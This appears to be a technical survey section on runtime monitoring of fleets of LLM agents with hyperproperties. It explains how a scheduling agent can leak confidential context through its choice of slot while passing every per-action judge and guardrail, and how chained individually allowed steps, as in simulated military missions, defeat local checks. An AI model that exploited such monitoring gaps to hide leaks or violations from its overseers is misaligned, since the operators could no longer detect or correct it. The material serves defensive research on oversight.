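No sample is large enough to distinguish every leaking agent from every harmless one. Pandey and colleagues note in their proof of Theorem 5 that for any finite sample, there are a harmless agent and a leaking agent that produce almost the same distribution of samples. Comparing runs removes the obstacle in Theorem 3, but if the agent is random, the comparison still gives only evidence with an error rate.

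### Judges, guardrails and an audit

Pandey and colleagues tested the calendar example on nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged ten versions of the scenario three times, for 30 judgments per condition.

| What the judge saw | Objections out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | 0 for seven judges, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
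| An openly forbidden action, one at a time | 30 for all nine |
| Both leaking runs together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

All nine judges blocked the openly forbidden action (forwarding data to an outsider) every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi-K2.6's three objections to the leaking runs are hard to tell apart from the occasional objections to harmless runs. Llama-4-Maverick's score shows that a judge can miss the leak even when it sees both runs.

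The published results include no harmless pairs as a control in the side-by-side condition, so a judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30. Those 30 judgments also cover only ten scenarios, each repeated three times, and the repetitions measure how consistent a judge is on the same scenario.

Pandey and colleagues compared six guardrails, including existing products and research designs, against eight classes of violation. They worked from the published designs without running them, and credited each with the strongest monitoring it could plausibly support. Asking a human to approve each tool call covers none of the eight classes. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covers one, RTBAS covers three and CaMeL covers five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which attach confidentiality labels to data and track them through the run, cover seven.

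All six checks miss the calendar leak. Labels don't help because no labelled data reaches the message. Only the *choice* of slot depends on the interview, and the slot number itself is not confidential. Bugs might make a real implementation perform worse than its design, but by Theorem 3 it could catch the leak only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

The calendar pair came from AL-SYNTH, a program that searches small models of an agent for the shortest runs that pass every local check and still break a global rule. Pandey and colleagues found that its results matched exhaustive enumeration for all 72 combinations of monitoring level and violation class. This is good evidence that the program has no encoding errors on those models, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the models resemble a real calendar service. Exhaustive checking is also practical only at small scale.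 In one model with 11 actions, the number of violating runs grew from 1 at three steps to 29,337 at seven.

One example of a violation, even in a small synthetic model, is enough to refute the claim that approving every action guarantees compliance. Pandey and colleagues also rebuilt the example in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and the guard again allowed every action in both runs. Neither test can measure how often real agents leak this way.

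An offline audit of a real agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no leak in 80 episodes that kept the free/busy information fixed and changed only the hidden reason. The reported 95 percent upper bound on the leak rate is 3.7 percent per episode. Because this kind of leak shows only when runs are compared, it is unclear what a per-episode rate means unless each episode is a matched pair of runs. Ten attempts to make the agent forward data to the wrong recipient also failed, and the agent did not exceed a narrow consent in any of ten chances to do so. With so few trials, the upper bound for each of these violations is 26 percent.

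The audit nearly produced the opposite result. An initial analysis showed a significant hidden signal that persisted across random seeds. When Pandey and colleagues read the raw outputs, they found the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ. The result therefore depended on which parts of the output they compared.

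### Violations inside one run

A monitor can detect some cumulative violations without comparing runs. For example, an assistant may have permission to make each of five small disclosures that together reveal too much. If all five occur in one run, a monitor that records the earlier ones can stop the fifth.

Pandey and colleagues tested this case with Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model, on a calendar task with a limit on cumulative disclosure. They ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it exceeded the limit in 20, a difference well within chance. With a guard that kept a running total and refused disclosures beyond the limit, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 control runs that should have passed. A second model, Gemma-4, never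 exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure also depends on the agent.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated military missions. In one scenario, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo description and then orders the crossing. Each step is allowed on its own. The monitor tracks the marking, the cargo description and the aircraft's position together, so it can refuse the crossing. In each of two mission domains, all nine attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it, and the monitor refused none of the nine harmless runs. However, it protects only the tools it covers, and in another test three tools that moved records reached a restricted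 result without passing the relevant check.

These results are a fair objection to treating every multi-step failure as a fleet problem. A better single-run monitor is often the right remedy, and it takes fewer resources. But it works only when the whole violation occurs within one run. If the five disclosures came from five instances, each monitor would count one and none would reach the limit. The operator needs a total across instances to catch that case, as with rule (b).

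### What an operator can still do

Pandey and colleagues leave three ways to detect a leak like the one in the calendar example and one way to prevent it.

A check on a single instance can catch leaks of confidential information if the operator accepts false alarms. The simplest check blocks every message the assistant sends after it has read anything confidential, but then a scheduling assistant with access to the full calendar could hardly ever propose a meeting. A milder check sends suspicious messages to a human, who must judge them without a second run for comparison.

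Offline audits avoid this problem because the auditor can repeat the same request with different hidden reasons as many times as the statistical analysis requires. The result applies to the model and settings tested. Pandey and colleagues warn that good behaviour in one model may not carry over to the next version, so each new version needs its own audit. An audit also can't stop a leak in live use.

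Comparing runs during operation could detect leaks sooner, but a live fleet may seldom include two instances that receive the same request and the same free/busy information with different confidential reasons behind it. An operator could create the missing run by repeating a request with the confidential reason replaced, but this requires a second execution. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests whether one field is equal across two executions of the same request, which makes the comparison less vulnerable to the biases language models show when they choose between two answers. The paper also describes work by Stein and colleagues, who pool evidence from 10 to 600 traces to find abuse spread across runs.

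The preventive option is to restrict what the agent sees. If the component that proposes a meeting receives only the free/busy information, the proposal can't depend on the interview, and no monitor has to check whether it does. According to Pandey and colleagues, this requires an extra execution and loses whatever the hidden context would have contributed. For example, an assistant that doesn't know about the interview can't leave its user a break after it. The restriction also doesn't help with a shared budget, because the instances in the opening example overspent when each one saw too little.

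## Which hyperproperties a monitor can decide

A monitor that reads the traces of the whole fleet can catch violations that a check of a single run would miss, but its traces cover only what has happened so far. Running instances may do more, and new instances may start. The monitor can still prove that a fleet has broken rule (a), (b) or (d). For rule (c), written as a requirement on separate traces, it can prove almost nothing, however long it runs.

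### Good sets, bad sets and monitorability

The good and bad prefixes of a single trace have counterparts for sets. Call a finite set $U$ of finite traces an observation. As before, $U \le V$ means that every trace in $U$ is the beginning of some trace in $V$, and $V$ may contain further traces as well. For a hyperproperty $H$, Finkbeiner and colleagues define

$$good(H)=\{\,U \mid \forall V\,(U\le V\Rightarrow V\in H)\,\},\qquad bad(H)=\{\,U \mid \forall V\,(U\le V\Rightarrow V\notin H)\,\},$$

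where $V$ ranges over all sets of infinite traces. A good set forces the verdict "satisfaction" and a bad set forces "violation". Any other observation leaves the verdict at "unknown".

A hyperproperty is monitorable if every observation $U$ has a finite extension $U'$ that settles the verdict:

$$\forall U\;\exists U'\;\big(U\le U'\;\wedge\;(U'\in good(H)\,\vee\,U'\in bad(H))\big).$$

The preprint of *Monitoring Hyperproperties* has an implication arrow after $U \le U'$ where this formula has "and". The arrow must be a slip. With it, one could choose the empty set as $U'$ for any non-empty $U$. The empty set does not extend $U$, so the implication would be true for every hyperproperty.

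Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict always remains possible, and the verdict may never come. "Never write to the network after reading a private file" is monitorable, yet an instance that obeys it gets the verdict "unknown" for as long as it runs. Stucki and colleagues give "always eventually $a$" as an example of a non-monitorable formula. If $a$ means "reports to the operator", the formula requires the instance to keep reporting forever. No finite record can show whether the formula holds, because the instance could still either keep reporting forever or stop.

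### How traces reach the monitor

Which verdicts are possible also depends on what can still arrive. Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish three input models:

- In the parallel model, a fixed number of traces run side by side, and each time step adds one event to every trace.
- In the unbounded sequential model, traces arrive one after another, and their number may grow forever.
- In the bounded sequential model, traces arrive one after another up to a known maximum.

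The choice of model can change the verdict. Suppose a fleet has two instances that started together, and no third instance can start. If their outputs have agreed so far and their authorised inputs now differ, they can no longer break rule (d), so a monitor can return "satisfaction". If a third instance may start, the monitor can't return that verdict.

None of the models describes a real fleet exactly. Instances start and stop at any time, so their number is not fixed, and they overlap instead of arriving one after another. The definition of monitorability above, which comes from the unbounded sequential model, is still the right one because it lets old traces lengthen and new ones appear in any order and without limit. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) also allows the number of executions to have no known bound.

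No input model includes a shared clock, so the results below assume that the operator has aligned the traces for rules that require it, such as rule (a). Rule (d) does not require a shared clock if every trace begins with the request, because step 0 then means the same thing on all traces.

### "For all" rules: violations but no confirmation

Take a rule of the form $\forall\pi_1\ldots\forall\pi_n.\,\psi$, where $\psi$ is the LTL part, and suppose that at least one choice of traces breaks $\psi$. (Otherwise the rule allows everything.) No monitor can ever confirm that an unbounded fleet satisfies this rule:

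1. Pick $n$ infinite traces $w_1,\ldots,w_n$ that together break $\psi$.
2. Let $U$ be any observation, however large and however compliant.
3. Continue the traces in $U$ in any way and add $w_1,\ldots,w_n$. The result extends $U$.
4. "For all" covers the added traces too, so this extension breaks the rule.
5. $U$ is therefore not a good set. Since $U$ could be any observation, the rule has no good sets.

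A bad prefix for $\psi$ consists of $n$ finite traces that violate $\psi$ however they continue. Once a fleet has produced such traces, more events and more instances can't repair the violation. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that in the unbounded model, a "for all" rule that does not allow everything is monitorable exactly when $\psi$ has at least one bad prefix. One is enough because new traces that begin with it can always appear. Chalupa and colleagues prove a corresponding condition for a larger class of formulas.

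The preprint has a stricter version of the theorem, which requires that every finite prefix of $\psi$ can be extended to a bad one. That condition is too strict for a fleet that can add instances. Two traces whose authorised inputs differ at step 0 can never break rule (d), so they have no bad continuation, but two other traces can still break the rule.

Rule (a) passes the test because three traces with different identifiers that all hold the credential at step 0 form a bad prefix one step long. The "weak until" version of rule (d) also passes, because two traces with the same authorised input and different outputs at step 0 form a bad prefix. A monitor can catch a fleet breaking either rule, but it can never certify that the fleet complies. The same is true of rule (b) when instances spend whole units, because eleven charges then form a bad prefix.

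The other version of rule (d), which compares outputs only if the inputs agree forever, has no bad prefix and so fails the test. *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider, nevertheless lists it among the formulas that a monitor can check for violations. This is correct only for runs that have ended, because while runs are in progress their inputs may still diverge, and the rule would then allow their outputs to differ. An operator who wants early warnings should therefore choose the "weak until" version.

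### Why rule (c) gets no verdict

Rule (c) requires every deployment to have an approval from another instance. Suppose instance 5 deploys at step 9 and no observed trace contains an approval. The monitor can't return "violation", because a trace it hasn't seen yet may contain an approval at step 4. Even if every deployment so far has an approval, the monitor can't return "satisfaction", because the next deployment may lack one. Bonakdarpour and colleagues give a close analogue from distributed computing, where every read of a register requires an earlier write to it in some trace.

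Stucki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about formulas of the form $\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\,\mathsf{G}\,F$. Here $F$ is a condition on two traces at a single step, without temporal operators. Write $F(v,v')$ for its truth value when $v$ describes the state of $\pi$ at that step and $v'$ the state of $\pi'$. The theorem uses two definitions:

- $F$ is reflexive if $F(v,v)$ is true for every $v$, so that every trace can serve as its own partner.
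- $F$ is serial if for every $v$ there is some $v'$ that makes $F(v,v')$ true, so that no single state rules out a partner.

The formula is non-monitorable if and only if $F$ is serial and not reflexive.

The earlier formula for rule (c) does not have this form, because it lets the approval come several steps before the deployment. A co-signature version does. Each instance has one partner for its entire run, and the partner must approve at the very step at which the instance deploys:

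$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\;\mathsf{G}\,\big(\pi\neq_{id}\pi'\;\wedge\;(d_\pi\rightarrow app(\pi',\pi))\big)$$

The condition is not reflexive, because no instance has an identifier different from its own. It is serial, because whatever an instance does at some step, another instance could be approving it at that step. By the theorem, the rule is non-monitorable, and we can also check this directly. Let $U$ be any observation.

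*$U$ is not bad*, because it can be extended to a fleet that complies. Suppose the observed instances never deploy again, and for each one add a new instance that approved all of its deployments at the right steps and never deploys anything itself. Each observed instance then has the new instance that approved its deployments as a partner. The new instances need no approvals, so each can take the instance it approved as its partner.

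*$U$ is not good.* If a new instance deploys after the last observed step and nobody approves, the extended fleet breaks the rule.

No observation is ever good or bad, so a correct monitor returns "unknown" forever.

The converse also holds. If either condition on $F$ fails, the formula becomes monitorable, but this is of limited use. For example, if the operator lets an instance count as its own approver, then $F$ is reflexive and every trace can be its own partner. The rule then forbids nothing, so the monitor can return "satisfaction" as soon as it starts.

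Suppose instead that the operator keeps the rule and adds to $F$ that nobody may deploy during a release freeze. $F$ is then not serial, because no partner trace can make up for a deployment during the freeze, so one such deployment permanently violates the rule. A monitor that reads one trace at a time could also catch this violation. Stucki and colleagues point out that whenever the condition is not serial, one trace is enough to falsify the rule, which is therefore not a proper hyperproperty. A missing approval outside the freeze still gets no verdict.

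The approval-first formula from the earlier section has the same quirk. If a run deploys at its first step, there is no earlier step for an approval, so the violation is permanent. Such a run can always appear, which makes the formula technically monitorable. But if the deployment comes at any later step, a monitor that finds no approval still cannot reach a verdict. An operator therefore needs to know which violations a monitor can detect, as well as whether the rule is monitorable.

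### What the complexity results measure

A program can decide whether a rule is monitorable if the rule's formula has only "for all" or only "there exists" quantifiers. Finkbeiner and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete in the unbounded model, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. Known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time. The same problem for plain LTL is also PSPACE-complete, so the extra traces do not move it into a harder class.

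The input in this result is the formula, so the test's difficulty depends on the formula's length. An operator would run the test once, before any instance starts. The result does not apply to the work the monitor does per event or to how that work grows with the size of the fleet.

No program can decide, for every formula that mixes the two quantifiers, whether the formula is monitorable. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to show the same for a richer language. The difficulty comes from satisfiability, which is whether any set of traces meets a formula. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for "for all, there exists" formulas. One can attach a non-monitorable clause to such a formula so that the clause has an effect only if the formula is satisfiable. A program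 that recognised monitorable formulas would then decide satisfiability, which is impossible. People can still work out individual rules by hand, as above for rule (c).

For the bounded model, Finkbeiner and colleagues reported that the problem is PSPACE-complete in the preprint but undecidable in a later version. If the bound $b$ is known, the problem is decidable, because "for all traces" becomes "and" over $b$ traces and "there exists a trace" becomes "or", which leaves an ordinary LTL formula. However, $k$ nested quantifiers can produce $b^k$ copies of the LTL part, so this argument does not establish the PSPACE bound.

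Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner instead measure how hard it is to check a formula against stored traces. If the log merges common beginnings into a tree, checking any fixed formula needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the log's size, however often the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists". A computer can therefore easily check whether tonight's log satisfies rule (c). But the answer covers only the traces in the log, and the possibility of further traces prevents a lasting verdict.

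### A limit on the number of runs

Limiting the number of runs is one way to get a verdict on rule (c). In the bounded sequential model, Finkbeiner and colleagues' algorithm stops when it reaches the maximum, so formulas with mixed quantifiers get a verdict by then. A bound also lets a monitor confirm rules (a) and (d), because no further run can break them once the last one has ended.

A monitor that has to wait for every trace reports violations late. Suppose an operator allows 500 runs a day, and at 9 a.m. instance 5 deploys software without an approval. The monitor can't return "violation" until it has the trace of the 500th run, because that run might contain the missing approval. If only 430 runs take place, the monitor has to wait until someone declares the day closed, and by then the software has been in service for hours.

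The number of runs must also stay within the bound. If a verdict assumes at most 500 runs and a 501st starts, that verdict rested on a false assumption. The identifiers in the traces also set a bound, but a monitor that must wait for a million traces is of little use.

### Knowledge of the system

The proof that rule (c) gets no verdict relies on the possibility that new instances appear that have approved everything. An operator may know that this can't happen, and gray-box monitoring uses such knowledge. Stucki and colleagues keep the definitions of good and bad sets but let $V$ range only over behaviours that the system can produce. This leaves fewer continuations to consider, so the monitor can reach a verdict for more sets of observations.

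Their main example is a privacy rule, distributed data minimality, under which a program may collect only the inputs it needs. For any two different values of an input, there must be some choice of the other inputs for which the two values lead to different outputs. This is again a "for all, there exists" rule, and a black-box monitor can't decide it when infinitely many inputs are possible. Take a program that receives $x$ and $y$ and always returns $x$. Two runs, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), both return 1. A black-box monitor can't rule out that $y$ affects the output for some other value of $x$. A monitor with access to the program's code can rule this out and report that the program collects $y$ needlessly.

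For rule (c), the operator may know that the permission system lets only instances 1 to 5 approve deployments. Once the monitor has those five traces up to the deployment and finds no approval in them, it can return "violation". This requires only a correct list of which instances can approve, which depends on ordinary access control.

An error in that account leads to wrong verdicts. If instance 6 can also approve but the operator forgot to list it, the monitor will report violations that did not happen. Listing too many possible approvers is safer than listing too few, but the monitor has to wait for another trace for each extra approver.

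Computability also limits gray-box monitoring. Stucki and colleagues call a monitor sound if it never returns a wrong verdict, and perfect if it also returns every verdict that the observation and the system determine. A monitor that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A perfect monitor may be impossible to build. For example, exact knowledge of a deterministic program settles whether it will halt, but no algorithm can determine this for every program. Their monitor for data minimality uses automated program analysis and returns "unknown" where the analysis is too imprecise.

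### Constructed traces

Chalupa and colleagues let the monitor construct the traces it is missing. The person who writes the rule also supplies a generator, a function that takes observed traces and returns constructed ones. "There exists a trace of the system" becomes "there exists a trace among those the generator returns". If every quantifier over observed traces is then "for all", the monitor can detect violations as it does for rules (a) and (d), provided that some finite observation can prove a violation.

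With this replacement, the monitor can soundly report a violation only if the generator returns every trace that could serve as a partner, because a violation means that no partner exists. It can soundly report that a partner exists only if the system can produce every trace the generator returns.

Constructed traces can also help a monitor detect violations faster, even when it could find them without such traces. In one experiment, a simulated robot crosses a grid of 100 cells towards a secret target while an observer sees only which area it is in. Two runs with the same public input should look the same to the observer. With a generator that sampled further runs for the same input, the monitor typically found a violation after one or two observed traces. Without the generator, it often needed hundreds, and in many cases it had found no violation when it stopped at 2,048. The averages come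 from only ten repetitions, but the difference is very large.

A second experiment used a secrecy rule that requires a matching run to exist. It covered 30 C and C++ programs, with 200 observed traces each. A monitor restricted to observed traces wrongly reported violations for several programs because the matching run was possible but had not taken place.

This approach does not work for rule (c), which requires that somebody actually approved the deployment. A constructed trace in which instance 8 approves it shows only that instance 8 could have done so. Generators suit rules about possible runs, such as the secrecy requirement in rule (d). One such generator repeats a request with the confidential reason replaced, as described earlier for the scheduling assistant.

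### Restating rule (c) on the joint log

The simplest remedy for rule (c) is to stop asking whether a suitable trace exists. On the joint log, the rule can read "an approval by another instance precedes each deployment". Let $dep_i$ mean that instance $i$ deploys and $app_{j,i}$ that instance $j$ approves a deployment by $i$. If each instance deploys at most once, the rule consists of one LTL formula for each instance $i$:

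$$\neg dep_i\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\bigvee_{j\neq i}app_{j,i}$$

This formula has no trace quantifiers. The log up to the first unapproved deployment is a bad prefix, so the monitor can return "violation" at that event.

This works because a complete joint log, unlike a set of traces, can't later gain an approval from an earlier time. If instance 5 deploys at 2 p.m. without prior approval, an approval at 2:01 doesn't change the verdict.

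The rule "every deployment is eventually approved" is non-monitorable even on a perfect joint log, because a missing approval may still come later and a future deployment may never get one. If the operator wants to allow approvals after the fact, the rule needs a deadline. For example, a log that reaches 3 p.m. without an approval for a 2 p.m. deployment is a bad prefix for "every deployment is approved within an hour".

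Bonakdarpour and colleagues do the opposite with mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a critical resource simultaneously. An ordinary LTL formula can express this requirement on a global record of the system. They rewrite it as a hyperproperty on the separate traces of the processes, because the global record is difficult or impossible to construct in many distributed systems. Restating rule (c) runs into the same difficulty. If instance 8 approved the deployment at 1:50 but its record reached the log only at 2:05, a monitor that treats the log as complete would already have reported a violation that never happened.

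### Rules about sets of traces

HyperLTL quantifies over single traces, while second-order hyperproperties also quantify over sets of traces. The standard example is common knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true on every trace that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. The fact is common knowledge if all agents know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. To test this, Beutner and colleagues start with the actual trace and add every trace that some agent can't distinguish from it. They repeat this for each added trace until there are no new traces to add. The fact is common knowledge if it is true on every trace in the resulting set.

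None of the four example rules needs such a set. One rule that does is "no instance deletes the old database until it is common knowledge in the fleet that the copy is complete".

In the parallel model, quantifying over sets of traces adds no expressive power, because with at most $b$ traces, $b$ ordinary quantifiers can replace one quantifier over sets. In the sequential model, no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule that quantifies over sets is monitorable, but Beutner and colleagues identify a large class of rules for which definite verdicts are possible. If a set of complete traces breaks one of these rules, every larger set containing it breaks the rule too (or the same is true of satisfaction). Their common-knowledge formula belongs to this class because another trace can only enlarge the set on which the fact has to be true. A monitor can therefore report that common knowledge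 fails as soon as it finds one trace in that set where the fact is false. Rule (c) on separate traces lacks this property, because the trace of an approver discovered later can turn a violation back into compliance.

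## How hyperproperty monitors work and how their cost grows

The standard monitor for a "for all" rule compares the fleet's traces in every combination. This finds any violation that finitely many finite traces can prove, but the work grows much faster than the fleet. Several techniques reduce this work, and for some rules a monitor can avoid comparing combinations altogether.

### Checking traces as they arrive

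Finkbeiner and colleagues first translate the LTL part of the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that makes one move per step. At each step it reads one event from every trace under comparison. For the "weak until" version of rule (d), it reads two traces and needs only two states:

- *Comparing* is the starting state. If the authorised inputs differ at this step, the automaton moves to *settled*. If the inputs and the outputs both agree, it stays where it is. If the inputs agree but the outputs differ, it has no move, and the monitor reports a violation.
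- *Settled* only leads back to itself, because nothing these two traces do later can break the rule.

The monitor runs one copy of the automaton for every tuple of traces, where a tuple assigns a trace to each quantified variable. It advances the copies as events arrive. If a copy has no available transition, the monitor returns that copy's tuple as evidence.

Suppose three instances handle refund requests. Each cell below gives the authorised input and then the output, with a dash for "none".

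| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | refund / – | receipt / – | – / grant |
| $t_2$ | refund / – | no receipt / – | – / refuse |
| $t_3$ | refund / – | receipt / – | – / refuse |

There are nine ordered pairs, but a trace always agrees with itself and the order within a pair doesn't matter, so three copies are enough:

| Pair | After step 0 | After step 1 | After step 2 |
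|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1, t_2$ | comparing | settled | settled |
| $t_1, t_3$ | comparing | comparing | violation |
| $t_2, t_3$ | comparing | settled | settled |

The monitor returns the pair $(t_1, t_3)$, so the operator knows which two instances to investigate. Instances 1 and 2 also gave different answers, but only one of their customers had a receipt. If the runs arrive one after another, the monitor stores $t_1$, compares $t_2$ with it, stores $t_2$, and then compares $t_3$ with both.

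Building the automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The operator only has to build it once per rule, but even that can take too long. Hahn reports in *Algorithms for Monitoring Hyperproperties* that the automaton for a secrecy rule with 128-bit inputs could not be built in reasonable time. 128 bits is about 16 characters of ordinary text, much less than a typical request to a language model. For rule (d), an operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary code compare the two inputs and pass the automaton only "same" or "different".

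### Checking a finished log backwards

An offline monitor can start at the last step and work backward. Whether an LTL formula is true at one step depends only on the events at that step and on what is true at the next step, which the monitor has already computed. Finkbeiner and colleagues do this with an alternating automaton, which a program can build in linear time.

For rule (d), the formula is true at a step if the inputs differ, or if the outputs agree and the formula is true at the next step. It counts as true beyond the end of the log, because "weak until" doesn't require the inputs ever to differ. For $t_1$ and $t_2$, the formula is false at step 2 but true at steps 1 and 0, so the pair complies. For $t_1$ and $t_3$, it is false at all three steps, so the pair violates the rule.

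The pseudocode in the preprint of *Monitoring Hyperproperties* runs this pass on each trace separately, which can't work for a formula that compares traces. The version in Hahn's tutorial runs it on tuples of traces. That version also handles rules that mix quantifiers, because the set of traces is fixed. An operator could therefore use it for a nightly check of rule (c), though in the worst case it has to go through every tuple.

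### Why old traces pile up

Unlike a monitor for an LTL formula, which can discard an event once the automaton has processed it, a monitor for a hyperproperty often has to keep earlier events. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a rule under which any two traces that agree on $p$ must also agree on $q$. The monitor has to store every pattern of $p$ seen so far with its matching pattern of $q$, because the next trace may repeat that pattern of $p$. Rule (d) has the same structure, with inputs for $p$ and outputs for $q$.

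With $n$ traces and $k$ quantifiers there are $n^k$ tuples. The $n$-th trace adds $n^k-(n-1)^k$ of them, or $2n-1$ when $k=2$, so each new instance costs more than the one before. Take a fleet of 30,000 concurrent instances:

- Rule (d) has two quantifiers, which gives 900 million ordered pairs, or about 450 million if order doesn't matter and no trace is paired with itself.
- Rule (a) has three, which gives about 4.5 trillion sets of three different instances.
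- Rule (b), written for whole units with eleven quantifiers, has about $2\times10^{49}$ tuples.

If each copy of the automaton takes one byte, the pairs for rule (d) take 450 megabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. Rule (a) would need 4.5 terabytes, and no computer could store the copies for rule (b). These two rules need so much memory because the monitor counts by comparing traces. A monitor that reads the joint log needs to store only the number of current holders for rule (a) and the total so far for rule (b).

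Rule (d) compares traces, but it doesn't need 450 million comparisons either. Its "weak until" formula is equivalent to requiring that traces have the same output at a step if their inputs have matched up to and including that step. A monitor can therefore keep a tree of input sequences and store one output at each node. When an instance produces an event, the monitor follows one branch and compares the new output with the stored one. In the refund example, the monitor stores "grant" from $t_1$ at the node for "refund, receipt, none" and detects a mismatch when $t_3$ reaches that node with "refuse". The work grows in proportion to the number of events, although the tree grows with every new input sequence.

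Rules that quantify over sets of traces can take much more computation to monitor. Beutner and colleagues point out that any of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ traces might be the one the rule requires, so their algorithm builds the required set step by step where it can.

### Making fewer comparisons

General-purpose monitors don't have such shortcuts built in, but they can detect some useful features of a formula automatically. Finkbeiner and colleagues test for three of these features with a satisfiability solver, and each test took less than a second on their examples.

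A formula is symmetric if swapping its trace variables doesn't change the result. Symmetry halves the work for two quantifiers and cuts it to about a sixth for three. A formula is reflexive if every trace passes when compared with itself. The monitor can then skip those comparisons, but with $n$ traces they make up only $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs.

Transitivity saves far more. If all traces must agree about $a$ at every step, the monitor can store the first trace and compare each later one only with that, so its memory no longer grows with the fleet. Rule (d) is not transitive. In the refund example, the pairs $(t_1,t_2)$ and $(t_2,t_3)$ both comply but $(t_1,t_3)$ doesn't, so a monitor that compared every trace only with $t_2$ would miss the violation.

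The monitor can also discard a trace if another one places at least the same constraints on future traces. Suppose no instance may write to a database at a step when some instance is migrating it. One trace contains a migration at step 1, another contains migrations at steps 1 and 2, and neither contains a write. The second trace rules out writes at both steps, so the first adds no further constraint. Finkbeiner and colleagues say that the second trace *dominates* the first, and prove that discarding dominated traces never changes the verdict. However, the monitor has to compare each new trace with the stored ones to find dominated traces, which also takes time.

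Finally, a monitor can store traces in a prefix tree, or trie, where traces share a path until they diverge. One copy of the automaton serves all the traces on a shared path, and the monitor splits that copy where the path branches. In tests with 500 traces of 30 steps, this made a large difference as long as the traces had common beginnings. Finkbeiner and colleagues left for future work the task of combining the trie with the removal of dominated traces.

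Both techniques work poorly when traces carry identifiers, and the formulas for rules (a) and (c) require them. If each trace has its own identifier from step 0, no two traces share a prefix, so a trie doesn't help. For rule (a), one instance also can't replace another that holds the credential at the same steps, because the monitor has to count both.

### What RVHyper's measurements cover

Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented these methods in a program called RVHyper. In one test, RVHyper monitored simulated circuits to check whether certain inputs affect certain outputs. The formula has the same form as rule (d), requiring outputs to agree until the permitted inputs differ. The first version used the features of the formula, and the second added the trie. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

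| Circuit | Traces | Copies, first version | Copies, second version | Time, first version | Time, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, larger | 1,000 | 499,500 | 127 | 16.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Multiplexer | 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 14.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Counter 1 | 1,636 | 1,659,446 | 2 | 28.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Counter 2 | 1,142 | 887,902 | 22,341 | 15.6 s | 0.3 s |

The figure 499,500 is the number of unordered pairs among 1,000 traces. The counter rows show more copies than this, probably because the number of traces varied between runs and runs with more traces add disproportionately many pairs to the average.

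Fewer copies don't always mean less time. The second version was faster on Counter 2 with 22,341 copies than on XOR with 127. Finkbeiner and colleagues report memory savings as numbers of copies and stored traces, not in bytes, so an operator can't use the results to work out how much memory to buy.

A fleet of 30,000 has about 18 times as many traces as the largest of these tests and more than 300 times as many pairs. At the first version's speed on the five-step XOR traces, checking the fleet's 450 million pairs would take a little over four hours, or about 50 minutes per step. This rough extrapolation suggests that comparing all pairs on one machine is feasible for a nightly audit of short runs but much too slow for live monitoring. The pairs are independent, so an operator could divide them among many machines.

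Finkbeiner and colleagues ran one experiment with more traces than that fleet. They generated 100,000 random traces and counted how many the monitor had to keep under a version of observational determinism that checks only the first few inputs. The fewer inputs the rule checked, the more traces the monitor could discard, and in the strictest settings it discarded most of them. They measured stored traces and violations, not running time. The savings are unlikely to carry over to natural-language requests, because under rule (d) a trace is redundant only if another trace contains the same inputs and outputs.

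Hahn compares the first version of RVHyper with a method that doesn't store traces explicitly. This method turns each event into a Boolean constraint on future traces and reports a violation when the constraints contradict each other. On the XOR circuit, it took 1.0 second with one kind of solver and 1.7 with another, compared with 16.9 for RVHyper. On a counter with 1,353 traces of 20 steps, it took 13.8 seconds with the first kind and 0.4 with the second, compared with 19.0 for RVHyper, so its speed depends heavily on the solver. The method handles only rules with two "for all" quantifiers, and it doesn't identify which traces caused a violation.

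### How the shape of the log matters

The logarithmic memory bound described earlier applies to logs stored as trees. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner also study logs stored as acyclic graphs, which merge common endings as well as common beginnings and can save much more space. The table shows how difficulty grows with the size of the compressed log:

| Quantifiers in the rule | Tree | Acyclic graph |
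|---|---|---|
| only "for all", or only "there exists" | L-complete | NL-complete |
| one switch between the two, as in rule (c) | L-complete | NP- or coNP-complete |
| unlimited switches | L-complete | PSPACE-complete |

L is the class of problems that can be solved with working memory logarithmic in the input size, and NL is the class that can be solved with the same amount on a machine that can guess. No known method solves NP-complete, coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

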